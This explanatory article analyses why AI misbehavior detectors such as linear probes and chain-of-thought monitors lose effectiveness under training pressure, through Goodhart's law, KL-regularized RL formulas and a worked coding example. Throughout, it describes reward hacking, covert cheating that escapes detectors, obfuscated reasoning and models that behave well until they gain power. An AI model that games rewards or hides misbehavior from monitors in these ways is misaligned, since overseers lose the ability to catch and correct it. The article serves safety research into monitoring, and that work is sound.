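# Why misbehavior detectors degrade when AI models are trained against them

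## What a detector is and how training can use it

A misbehavior detector is a procedure that scores an AI model's internal activity, written reasoning or output for signs that the model is lying, sabotaging a task or cheating on a test. Developers use detectors because a model's output can look fine even when the model has misbehaved. They can also use a detector in training by lowering the model's reward whenever the detector's score is high, in the hope that the model learns to behave. But a model can get a low score either by behaving well or by misbehaving in a way the detector misses, and the training rewards both. Economists have known a version of this problem since the 1970s as Goodhart's law, which is often used to explain why detectors get worse when models are trained against them.

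### How reward changes a model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Token by token it builds up whole answers, so one can treat the model as a rule that gives every possible answer some probability. Such a rule is a policy. In reinforcement learning the policy writes several answers to the same problem, and a grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, gives each answer a number, the reward. An update then shifts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behavior. In the simplest version, each answer y contributes a shift proportional to

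(R − R̄) · ∇ log π(y)

where R is the reward for y, R̄ is the average reward of the batch, π(y) is the probability that the policy gave to y, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction of change in the weights that makes y more probable. Answers with above-average reward become more likely and the rest less likely.

Training makes an answer more or less probable based only on the reward it earns. Suppose a programming task gives full reward to any program that passes ten tests. A program that solves the problem and one that only prints the ten expected results earn the same reward, so training makes both more probable. Printing the results is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task.

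Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes using reinforcement learning to teach them to do this. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that when the reward depends only on the final answer, training shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to that answer. The reasoning is therefore worth reading, because it can contain things that would lower the reward if they appeared in an output, such as a stated intent to cheat.

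### What a probe and a reasoning monitor read

As a model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations, and they carry information about the text that the model may never put into words. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the result with a threshold. In symbols, the probe computes

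s = σ(w · h + b)

and flags the case when s exceeds the threshold τ. Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To find w, a developer collects activations from examples with known labels, honest and dishonest answers for instance, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups. This takes surprisingly little data. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted each of their probes on 500 examples from a model with a billion weights.

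Probes also cost little to run, because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. Google DeepMind now runs probes in Gemini to spot users who want help with cyberattacks.

A reasoning monitor is usually another language model that reads the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) and flags anything suspicious. Korbak and colleagues argue that current models need this written reasoning as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, so a plan that takes much thought should leave some trace in the text, though misbehavior that takes little thought may leave none. The method also depends on models reasoning in ordinary language, which may not last. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra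 model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes a design in which part of the reasoning never becomes natural language, although OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, complained that the original press report had caused undue alarm.

### Catch rate and AUROC

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior. For a detector that produces scores, researchers commonly report the catch rate and the AUROC. The catch rate is the share of misbehavior that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both the catch rate and the number of false alarms. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives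 an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch little misbehavior when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. When the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. Low false alarm rates matter in practice because a company that checks a million harmless turns a day would get 20,000 false alarms a day even at a 2% rate. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure of lie detection but acknowledges that real deployments need strict limits on false alarms. So if a detector still has an AUROC of 0.97 after training, that isn't enough to tell how much misbehavior it would catch within those limits.

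### Four ways to use a detector

In the mildest use, the developer runs the detector and people investigate what it flags, but the developer never uses its score to update the model. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes this kind of monitoring across the model's full record of work, including its chains of thought. Monitoring can still put some pressure on the model. Developers who spot a cheat in the reasoning tend to fix the training task that allowed it, and Korbak and colleagues warn that, over many training runs, such fixes might favor models whose reasoning reveals less.

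A developer can also discard what the detector flags. Korbak and colleagues mention blocking a suspicious response or replacing it with a safer action, and going back to an earlier saved version of a model whose reasoning has become harder to monitor. Discarding changes no weights, but it selects for answers or models that look good to the detector, for whatever reason. For example, a developer might sample 32 answers and keep the one with the lowest score, or train ten models and release the one with the fewest flags.

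Subtracting the score from the reward brings the detector into training proper. The policy now earns

R = R_task − λs

where R_task is the reward for the task, s the detector's score and λ the weight of the penalty. The detector is one more grader here, and the policy receives a single number per answer with no indication of what produced it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used the positive version of this scheme: they rewarded a model with 12 billion weights when probes judged that it had properly retracted or corrected a factual error. The full system, with probes also running at the time of use and picking the best of 32 corrections, hallucinated 58% less than the original model, though only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the policy itself making fewer errors. They ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the policy's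 text, so the policy could change its reward only by changing what it wrote.

A detector can also become part of the reward by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a case at OpenAI in which graders whose scores contributed to the reward received the chain of thought as input in some training runs for recent models.

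Differentiating through the detector gives training far more information. The developer adds the score to the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, and computes how the score would change with each activation. For a linear probe the answer is short:

∂s/∂h = s(1 − s) · w

The gradient is the probe's weights times a positive number. It therefore specifies exactly which activations each update should move, in which direction and in what proportion, so the policy doesn't first have to produce a low-scoring answer by chance. Wehner and Fritz used this gradient while training their small model on toxic comments. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, a small improvement.

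*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay defending such research, treats the difference between rewards and gradients as important but says that nobody knows how much harder a probe is to break without gradients. A commenter guesses that reward-based training could have worse side effects, because it might produce changes that also defeat other probes, while gradients through one probe would probably defeat only that probe. Whether developers should keep detectors out of training altogether remains disputed.

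### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. In 1970 he had estimated how much money people and firms in Britain would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates, and the relation looked stable. The Bank used his result as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relation would let it control the quantity of money through interest rates alone. The new system began in 1971. Banks, now free to compete, offered much better rates on deposits, and in 1972 and 1973 the broad measure of money grew far faster than the relation predicted. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relation broke down within a couple of years. Critics blamed lax policy, but he attributes a large part of the failure to the switch to the new system.

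Goodhart's law began as a joke in a footnote to a paper that Charles Goodhart wrote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia and republished as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

In the British episode, narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main indicator, stayed in line with the old relation through the same turbulent years. Goodhart saw this pattern in other countries too, where the relation for the central bank's preferred indicator almost always failed worst. Narrow money was roughly like a held-out detector in AI training, one that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to check the result.

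The law later spread well beyond banking. A University of Cambridge page credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with a shorter, more general version, roughly that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This version applies directly to machine learning, because a reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Manheim and Garrabrant, who applied the idea to machine learning and AI alignment, say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They sort these effects into four kinds and argue that the danger grows as optimization becomes more powerful.

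For a misbehavior detector, the goal is good behavior and the proxy is a low score. Training can weaken the link between score and misbehavior that held when the developer built the detector. The analogy with banking is imperfect because banks changed their conduct for profit, whereas a policy needs no motive. If updates favor answers with low scores, misbehavior can continue while the signs of it disappear. Researchers call this obfuscation, whether or not the model has anything resembling an intention to hide.

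### What "the detector degraded" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for at least three different situations, and the remedies differ.

A detector's catch rate can fall because the mix of misbehavior has shifted toward kinds it was always bad at catching. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of one kind of cheating and 10% of another. With 80 cases of the first kind and 20 of the second, it catches 74 out of 100. If training cuts the first kind to 10 cases and leaves the second unchanged, it catches 11 out of 30. The catch rate has dropped from 74% to about 37%, even though the detector is the same and there is less cheating overall. Real probes plausibly have such gaps from the start. *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly fitted simple probes to a narrow class of deception, while models may represent different forms of deception differently.

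Alternatively, the signal may have moved to where a newly fitted detector would find it. A spam filter that looks for last year's phrases misses this year's spam, but the same kind of filter works again once it is fitted to recent mail. Wehner and Fritz saw a faint version of this after differentiating through a probe. That probe's AUROC was 0.942, against 0.974 in a run without the penalty, while newly fitted probes of the same type reached 0.973. These small differences come from a single run on a small model, so they illustrate the idea more than they establish it. Wehner and Fritz also suspect that training had mostly lowered all the scores without changing their order. In that case, a lower threshold would repair much of the damage, while the old threshold would miss cases that the AUROC would not reflect.

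In the worst case, no detector of that type can read the signal any longer, just as a metal detector cannot find a ceramic knife, however carefully the guard adjusts it. For a linear probe, this would happen if the model came to encode the relevant information in a form that no weighted sum picks out. A different type of detector might still work, as an X-ray machine does on the knife. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* suggests that this outcome is to be expected mainly when developers repeatedly refit the probe during training, because each round adds pressure against being readable by probes at all. It presents this as an intuition that should be tested.

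The Goodhart account of how detectors come to fail in these ways makes four claims:

1. A penalty on detection makes low-scoring outputs more probable, and misbehavior that the detector misses scores as low as honest work.
2. A detector, and a linear probe above all, reads only a small part of what goes on in a model, which leaves a lot of room for misbehavior outside its view.
3. Whether training ends in honesty or in concealment depends on which costs the policy less, in lost reward and in distance from its starting point.
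4. A detector that made concealment the more expensive of the two would turn the same pressure toward honest behavior.

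## Why a penalty on detection selects for undetected misbehavior

The claim that a penalty on detection favors undetected misbehavior rests on four premises:

1. The penalty depends on the detector's score and on nothing else about the answer.
2. Some misbehavior gets a low score.
3. That misbehavior still earns the reward for the task.
4. Training can reach it, either because the policy already produces it now and then or because small changes to the weights lead there step by step.

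If all four conditions hold, undetected cheating earns a high reward, so training updates make it more probable. The penalty makes detected cheating less probable. Because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, the probability that detected cheating loses is divided between undetected cheating and honest work, in shares that can be calculated.

### The policy that training aims for

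Developers often restrain reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before this training began. The charge is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence

KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, p₀(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to y, and p(y) is the probability that the policy gives to it. The divergence is zero if the two models agree on every answer. It grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives.

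With a detector in the reward, the goal of training is the policy that maximizes

average of [R(y) − λD(y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here R(y) is the task reward for the answer y, D(y) the detector's score for it, λ the weight of the detector's penalty, and β the price of moving away from the reference model. The best policy has a simple form:

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp( (R(y) − λD(y)) / β ) / Z

The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its net reward. The smaller β is, the more a difference in reward changes the probabilities, and the further the policy moves from where it started. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats p₀ as a prior belief, the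 exponential factor as the evidence that the reward provides, and β as a temperature.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Call the policy in the formula p*. Some algebra turns the quantity to be maximized into

−β · KL(p ‖ p*) + β · log Z

The second term is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that maximizes the first term. A divergence is never negative, so the first term is at most zero, and it equals zero only when p = p*.

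Physicists know this form as the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same objective covers training on human preferences and training on answers that a program can check. The algorithms used in practice only approximate this objective, so the formula describes where training pushes a policy, and a real run may stop well short of that point.

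Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another gets rid of Z. For two cheats a and b that earn the same task reward, R drops out too:

p(a) / p(b) = p₀(a) / p₀(b) · exp( −λ(D(a) − D(b)) / β )

If the detector scores a higher than b, any positive λ shifts the balance from a to b. Honest work doesn't appear in this expression, so cheating shifts toward the less detectable kind whether or not honest work also becomes more common.

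### A worked example

Suppose a coding model's answers fall into three groups: honest work, overt cheating that the detector usually flags, and covert cheating that it usually misses. Honest work gets a lower average reward than cheating because it sometimes fails the tests. D is the chance that the detector flags an answer. With β = 0.1, each extra 0.1 of net reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 2.7.

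| | Honest work | Overt cheating | Covert cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share (p₀) | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Task reward (R) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a flag (D) | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Share after training, λ = 0 | 1.0% | 96.5% | 2.5% |
| Share after training, λ = 1 | 47.0% | 0.7% | 52.3% |

With λ = 0, the detector does not affect the shares. The exponential factor is e⁵, about 148, for honest work and e¹⁰, about 22,026, for either kind of cheating. Multiplying by the starting shares gives 89, 8,590 and 220, and dividing each by their sum gives the shares in the table. Nearly all behavior is now overt cheating, and the detector catches 88% of all cheating.

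With λ = 1, the net rewards become 0.48 for honest work, 0.10 for overt cheating and 0.90 for covert cheating. Overt cheating, which used to earn the most, now earns the least. The weighted factors are about 72.9, 1.1 and 81.0, in the same order. Honest work recovers to 47.0% of answers and overt cheating almost disappears, but covert cheating grows from 2.5% to 52.3%. The catch rate is now 11%.

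When trained with the penalty, the model misbehaved in 53% of answers, down from 99% when trained without it. But the detector caught little of the remaining misbehavior, although the detector itself had not changed. The share of answers flagged fell from 87% to 7%, so a developer who counted only flags would conclude that misbehavior had fallen by more than nine tenths, when it had fallen by less than half. Undetected misbehavior rose from 12% of all answers to 47%. The model also misbehaved more than it did before any training, when the rate was 40%.

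A heavier penalty never raises the catch rate, even with numbers other than these. Under the formula, each small increase in λ lowers the rate in proportion to the variance of D across the remaining misbehavior, divided by β. That variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if the detector scores all misbehavior alike, in which case the rate doesn't change. Even if a penalty made a model almost perfectly honest, the few cheats left would still tend to be the ones that are hard to catch, so a falling catch rate doesn't by itself prove that the penalty did more harm than good.

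*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments with reasoning monitors as showing that a penalty can suppress the visible evidence of misbehavior faster than it reduces the misbehavior itself.

### Yudkowsky's version and the dispute over it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument in 2022 in item 27 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will end in catastrophe. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Training against a detector of unaligned thoughts, he argued, selects partly for thoughts that are more aligned (closer to what people want from the system) and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

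The example illustrates both parts of his claim. The penalty reduces overt cheating by about 96 percentage points, while honest work rises by 46 points and covert cheating by 50.

His short sentence leaves out the word "partly", and some readers objected to the impression this gives. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, published later in 2022, collects eight team members' opinions of his whole list. One agreed with item 27 and called it an important point to be careful about. Another mostly agreed but found the wording misleading, because it suggests that training definitely produces a deceptive model when it might produce an aligned one. A third wasn't sure how much the problem would matter in practice. The criticism of the wording seems right. The formula guarantees a shift from detectable to less detectable cheating, but it doesn't determine how the probability taken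 from detectable cheating is divided between honest work and concealed cheating. With other numbers, honest work would have received the larger share.

In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned the argument into a rule. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay, quotes him as saying that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to inspect that method. He called breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique". The name stuck, though some researchers dislike it. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, also from 2026, calls blanket objections to using a model's internals in training "overblown".

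None of the four premises is specific to activations or reasoning, so they apply equally to a grader of final outputs and do not support the exact line that Mowshowitz draws. A person who rates answers is a detector of bad answers, and gives high ratings to bad answers that look good. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends training on internals by arguing that all training optimizes some proxy for good behavior and questioning why only this one should be off limits. The alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts the same premise but draws the opposite conclusion. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he objects even to training on human ratings of outputs, because it rewards bad behavior that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find.

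One argument for keeping some detectors out of training is that a developer who trains only on outputs can still look for misbehavior in the model's reasoning and activations. Training on the activations too leaves fewer places to look. This argument applies even if the penalty itself would do more good than harm.

### No intent to hide is needed

The formula determines an answer's new probability from its starting probability, task reward and score. It does not include what the model knows or wants, although words like "evade" and "conceal" suggest a model that knows about the detector and wants to get past it. In the example, one cheat in forty was covert at the start, perhaps only because of ordinary variation between answers. Training raised that share because covert cheats were penalized less.

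*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a forum post, offers an analogy from evolution. A robot measures activity in the amygdala, which the post treats as the brain's center of anger. Whenever the human population passes a million, the robot removes the half with the highest readings. People would become calmer for a while, but over many generations evolution would favor those whose anger arises in a region the robot doesn't measure. People would end up as angry as ever, even though no one had tried to fool the robot.

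The post concludes that a single round of such selection is much safer than repeated rounds with further training in between. The three groups of answers allow a rough check. Suppose a developer samples answers from the starting model, discards every flagged one and trains the model to reproduce the rest, without a task reward. After one round, cheating falls from 40% to 7.5% of answers and the catch rate falls from 88% to 75%. After three rounds, cheating is down to 1.3% and the catch rate to 14%. The detector then misses about as large a share of cheating as it did under the penalty, but little cheating remains because nothing in this procedure rewards it. If the developer then resumed training on a task reward that favors cheating, the remaining kinds of cheating would become more common, and they would mostly be covert. This supports the post's warning about returning to ordinary training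 afterwards, although a few rounds of filtering without such a reward look less dangerous than one would expect from the evolutionary argument.

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) similarly treats deceptive reasoning as the rational result of optimizing an incomplete reward. He shows that when two answers earn nearly the same reward, a tiny change in the reward can make the best policy jump from one to the other. In the example, overt and covert cheating earn the same task reward, so without a KL penalty, even a minute penalty on detection would move the best policy entirely to covert cheating. Xu also proves that entropy regularization removes these jumps but makes behavior more random. Entropy regularization is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference model that gives every answer the same probability.

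A model that did understand how its developers monitored it might produce covert cheats more often from the start, so p₀ for covert cheating would be higher in the formula. Training would then have more covert cheats to reinforce, but the penalty would still favor undetected cheating over detected cheating.

### Where the premises can fail

A plain penalty depends only on the detector's score. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that such a penalty is quite likely to teach misbehavior that is hard to detect, and lists several other ways a developer can respond to a detection. Training only on answers that pass the detector has the same problem, because the score still determines which answers are used. A more promising idea in the essay is to have a language model describe the detected misbehavior at several levels of generality, turn the description into a principle, and train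 the policy on that principle. This could discourage related misbehavior that the detector misses. However, the essay presents no experiment on this, and a judge that grades answers against the principle would be another imperfect proxy.

The formula also treats each answer separately, so it leaves out effects that spread between answers through the network's shared weights. If overt and covert cheating draw on the same internal machinery, updates against overt cheating may weaken covert cheating too, and the model may learn something closer to "don't cheat" than to "don't get caught". Training could then produce more honest work than the formula implies. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* predicts that this kind of training will work best where it shapes how a model generalizes. The spillover could also go the other way, with a habit of leaving things out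 of the reasoning spreading from one task to others.

Detectors such as the *AgentDecept* probe miss a lot of deception even before anyone trains against them. But a penalty selects for undetected cheating only if the misses depend on features of the answer, so that some kinds of cheating reliably get lower detector scores than others. If a monitor missed one cheat in ten at random, every kind of cheating would receive the same average penalty over many samples, so training would not favor one kind over another.

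If a detector had no such weak spots, penalizing detection would amount to penalizing misbehavior, and raising λ would make the policy more honest. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) allows that this could happen, leaving problematic thoughts with "nowhere to hide", but considers it unlikely for language models. A developer may not need a detector that good, because it only has to cover the misbehavior that the policy can reach during training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that several strong detectors with different weaknesses might together cover nearly all of it. Detectors do differ in their weaknesses. For example, in *HACKTRACE* (2026), which studies cheating in generated code, one detector's AUROC on the policy's own answers fell to between 0.13 and 0.18 (below chance, though with wide error margins), while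 another's was still 0.98 after 240 training steps.

For the penalty to select for undetected cheating, that cheating must also earn reward. The most direct way to keep it from earning reward is to repair the task, for instance by adding tests that a fake solution fails. This works whether or not the detector would have caught the cheating. But developers can repair only the flaws that someone has noticed, and a penalty that removes signs of cheating from the model's reasoning also removes clues that would help people find flaws.

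Cheating may also earn less reward if hiding it from the detector makes it less likely to succeed. In many cases, the task gives the model no reason to do what the detector penalizes. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces an abstract by Kaufmann and colleagues, who sort rewards on a model's reasoning by whether they are aligned with the reward on its output, unrelated to it, or in conflict with it. They predicted that only conflict would make the reasoning less informative to a monitor, and their experiments confirmed that conflict does. They also found that conflicting rewards are difficult to optimize. A penalty on signs of cheating clearly conflicts with the output reward when cheating raises that reward, but a penalty on unreadable prose probably doesn't.

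The remaining premise is that training can find covert cheats. In theory it almost always can, because a language model gives nearly every possible answer some probability above zero, and the formula multiplies that probability however small it is. In practice, training on rewards can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. A kind of cheat with a probability of 1% is almost certain to appear among 500 sampled answers. If its probability is one in a million, the chance that it appears among them is about 1 in 2,000, and a short training run may well end before it does. If the policy never produces a covert cheat, the probability that overt cheating loses goes to honest work.

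Byrnes relies on a limit of this kind. He accepts that Yudkowsky's argument applies to language models but defends a design based on the human brain, in which reward signals cannot directly alter the part of the system that the detector reads. In a footnote added later, he concedes that if a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the detector arises by chance, the reward will reinforce it. A partly deceptive plan may also get slightly more reward than the alternatives, and the system can then move toward the full version in small steps. But in his design the reward cannot directly create such a plan when nothing like it exists. Ordinary language models lack this separation between the reward signals and what the detector reads, and a developer who differentiates through the detector weakens the limit further.

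## The four kinds of Goodhart effect, applied to detectors

According to Goodhart's law, a measure will fail under optimization pressure. The remedy depends on how it fails, which the law doesn't cover. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distinguished four mechanisms, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. He and David Manheim defined them more precisely in their 2018 paper. Garrabrant writes V for the true goal and U for the proxy. For a detector, V is how well the model behaves and U is how innocent its answers look to the detector, so a low detector score means a high U.

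### Regressional effects: selecting for error

Anyone who selects for a high proxy value also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the simplest model the proxy is the goal plus an error, U = V + X, where V and X are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. Their variances, σV² and σX², measure how widely each one spreads. For normal variables the best estimate of V from U is a straight line through zero with slope Cov(V, U) / Var(U). The covariance is σV², because X is unrelated to V, and the variance of U is σV² + σX². This gives

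E[V | U = u] = u · σV² / (σV² + σX²)

where the left side is the average of V among cases whose proxy value is u. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. An answer that looks 2 points better than average is then only 1 point better on average, and the other point is error.

Suppose a developer trains ten models and releases the one that scores best on the detector. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If V and X both have a variance of 1, the chosen model will score about 2.18 points above average but actually be only about 1.09 points better. It's still the right model to choose. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this the most benign of the four effects and also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy isn't identical to the goal.

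A regressional effect therefore makes real progress a constant fraction of apparent progress, but never turns it into decline. A developer can recognize the effect by checking a sample of answers by hand and plotting real behavior against the score. A more accurate detector shrinks the effect. A second detector can also give a fair estimate of the real gain if its errors are independent of the first one's. If the errors instead correlate at 0.5, and real behavior and both detectors' errors have equal variance, the second detector will show three quarters of the apparent gain when only half of it is real.

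Real detectors fit the assumptions poorly. Cheating is often yes-or-no, a probe's score stays between 0 and 1, and its errors depend on the kind of cheating. The formula works better for comparing models by their average scores on a limited test, since the sampling error in an average is close to normal and depends little on the model's true quality.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that this isn't Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but if taller players are better on average, it doesn't become a worse guide when a scout starts using it. The post argues for keeping the name for failures beyond this unavoidable error. That seems sensible for detectors too, because a developer shouldn't blame training for misses the detector was already making before it.

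The post sets aside the fact that two variables correlate less strongly when one looks at only part of their range. In the normal model with equal variances, U and V have a correlation of 0.71 overall, but only 0.38 among the 10% of answers that look most innocent. So a developer who tests a detector on answers that passed a filter will get worse results, even if neither the detector nor the model has changed.

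### Extremal effects: leaving the familiar range

An extremal effect occurs when optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. One is an oversimplified measure, like a straight line that fits only a short stretch of a curve. The other is a change in the relation itself, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

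*Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates the effect with two correlated normal variables, U and V, after removing every point outside a large circle. Someone samples points and keeps the one with the highest U. As the number of samples grows, the chosen point's V at first rises along with its U. With enough samples, though, the chosen point lies near the part of the circle's edge where U is largest, and V there is only average. U and V are still correlated among ordinary points, but the edge now determines which point is chosen.

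A linear probe is exposed to both causes. It assumes a very simple relation, a weighted sum, and the developer usually fits it to a modest number of answers from the model before training. Training can then move the model toward activations unlike any in that sample. If so, real behavior should improve for a while, then stall or get worse while the score keeps improving. Developers can check for this by labeling new answers at intervals during training. A regressional error stays in proportion to the apparent gain, so an error that grows faster than the gain points to an extremal effect.

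The remedy is to optimize less hard, by stopping early, using a KL penalty, or sampling at random from the best-scoring tenth of answers instead of taking the best one (quantilization). Refitting the detector to fresh answers should also help, as long as the policy still represents misbehavior in a form a new detector can learn.

### Causal effects: changing the score directly

A causal Goodhart effect occurs when an action changes the proxy without advancing the goal. Misbehavior leaves signs in a model's activations, and those signs raise the detector's score, so a low score is evidence of good behavior. But lowering the score doesn't necessarily make the model behave well.

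Manheim and Garrabrant write that an intervention can act on a shared cause of the goal and the measure, on a link between them, or on the measure alone. For an example of a shared cause, suppose that hard tasks lead a model both to cheat and to write hesitantly, and that a monitor has learned to give hesitant writing a higher score. Training the model to sound confident would lower the score without reducing the cheating. Wehner and Fritz suspect that their training mostly lowered all the probe's scores without changing their order, which would be a case of acting on the measure alone.

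According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, causal Goodhart effects disappear when one only selects cases with a high proxy value instead of producing them. A developer could therefore compare low-scoring answers from the original model with equally low-scoring answers from the trained policy. If the original model's answers are honest and the trained policy's are not, training has probably lowered the score in some way other than by improving behavior.

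Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of the causal kind. Differentiating through a probe looks like one because each update changes the activations that the probe reads, but those activations also produce behavior. Removing the pattern that the probe detects will hinder cheating only if the model relies on that pattern to cheat, rather than producing it as a by-product. A developer who doesn't know which is the case can filter answers instead of training on them. The developer can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, as Prasad and colleagues did.

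### Adversarial effects: an agent with other goals

In the adversarial kind, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes this as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. This kind also includes a model that behaves well in training because it lacks the power to do what it wants, then stops behaving well once it has that power.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial effects by whether the regulator supplies the incentive. The regulator does so in "cobra effects", named after a story, possibly untrue, in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras until people began breeding cobras for the reward. In "adversarial misalignment", the agent already has its own goal and chooses its actions knowing that the regulator will select on the measure. It can favor cases in which its own goal and the measure's error are both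 high. Even if the agent's selection rule is uncorrelated with its goal across all cases, the two are correlated among the cases that pass the regulator's test.

With a detector, this would mean that misses cluster where they most help the model, so average accuracy would be a poor guide to the worst cases. The misses would also depend on what the model knows. Researchers could look for this dependence by comparing how a model behaves with and without information about how they monitor it.

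There are few remedies for this. Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret, which might work against weaker adversaries but probably not against a superintelligent one. He also suggests choosing a very simple proxy and optimizing it so hard that no adversary can add anything to the plan that scores highest. He stresses that this is not a good plan, but he has no other.

### Which kind the selection argument describes

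A penalty can select for undetected misbehavior even when there is no agent and no answers are unfamiliar. In the example with honest work, overt cheating and covert cheating, the detector's chance of flagging each group stays the same, but the share of unflagged answers that are honest falls from 92% before training to 49% after training with the penalty.

This is closest to a regressional effect, because training selects for the detector's errors along with good behavior. But the regressional formula assumes that selection depends only on the proxy and that the proxy's errors are independent of the goal. A policy trained against a detector also receives a task reward, which in the example is higher for cheating. Training therefore favors cheating answers that the detector mistakenly scores low. As a result, the model could end up cheating more than it did before training, which the regressional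 formula rules out when the proxy has improved. Real training can also add extremal and causal effects.

Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights step by step, can produce the same statistical result as an adversary, although it has no goals and so can't be one by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. In Garrabrant's model of the adversarial kind, an agent with a different goal W arranges for high values of the proxy U to coincide with high values of W instead of the true goal V. If W is the task reward, training on R_task − λs, where s is the detector score, tends to do the same, because it favors answers that combine a low s with a high task reward. Manheim and Garrabrant's equation for the cobra effect has the same form, with the agent's new goal equal to its old goal plus the regulator's measure.

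*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that three of the four Goodhart categories describe statistics while the adversarial one describes agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. It more or less accepts this as the best anyone can realistically do. In a reply below the post, Manheim writes that all failures with several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, "adversarial" tells us who or what causes a failure, and the other three labels tell us how it happens.

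Identifying the kind of Goodhart effect matters most when developers decide what to keep secret. Hiding a detector may help against a model that tries to evade it, but it doesn't prevent training from selecting on the detector's score, because that selection doesn't depend on what the model knows. To avoid it, developers have to keep the score out of training.

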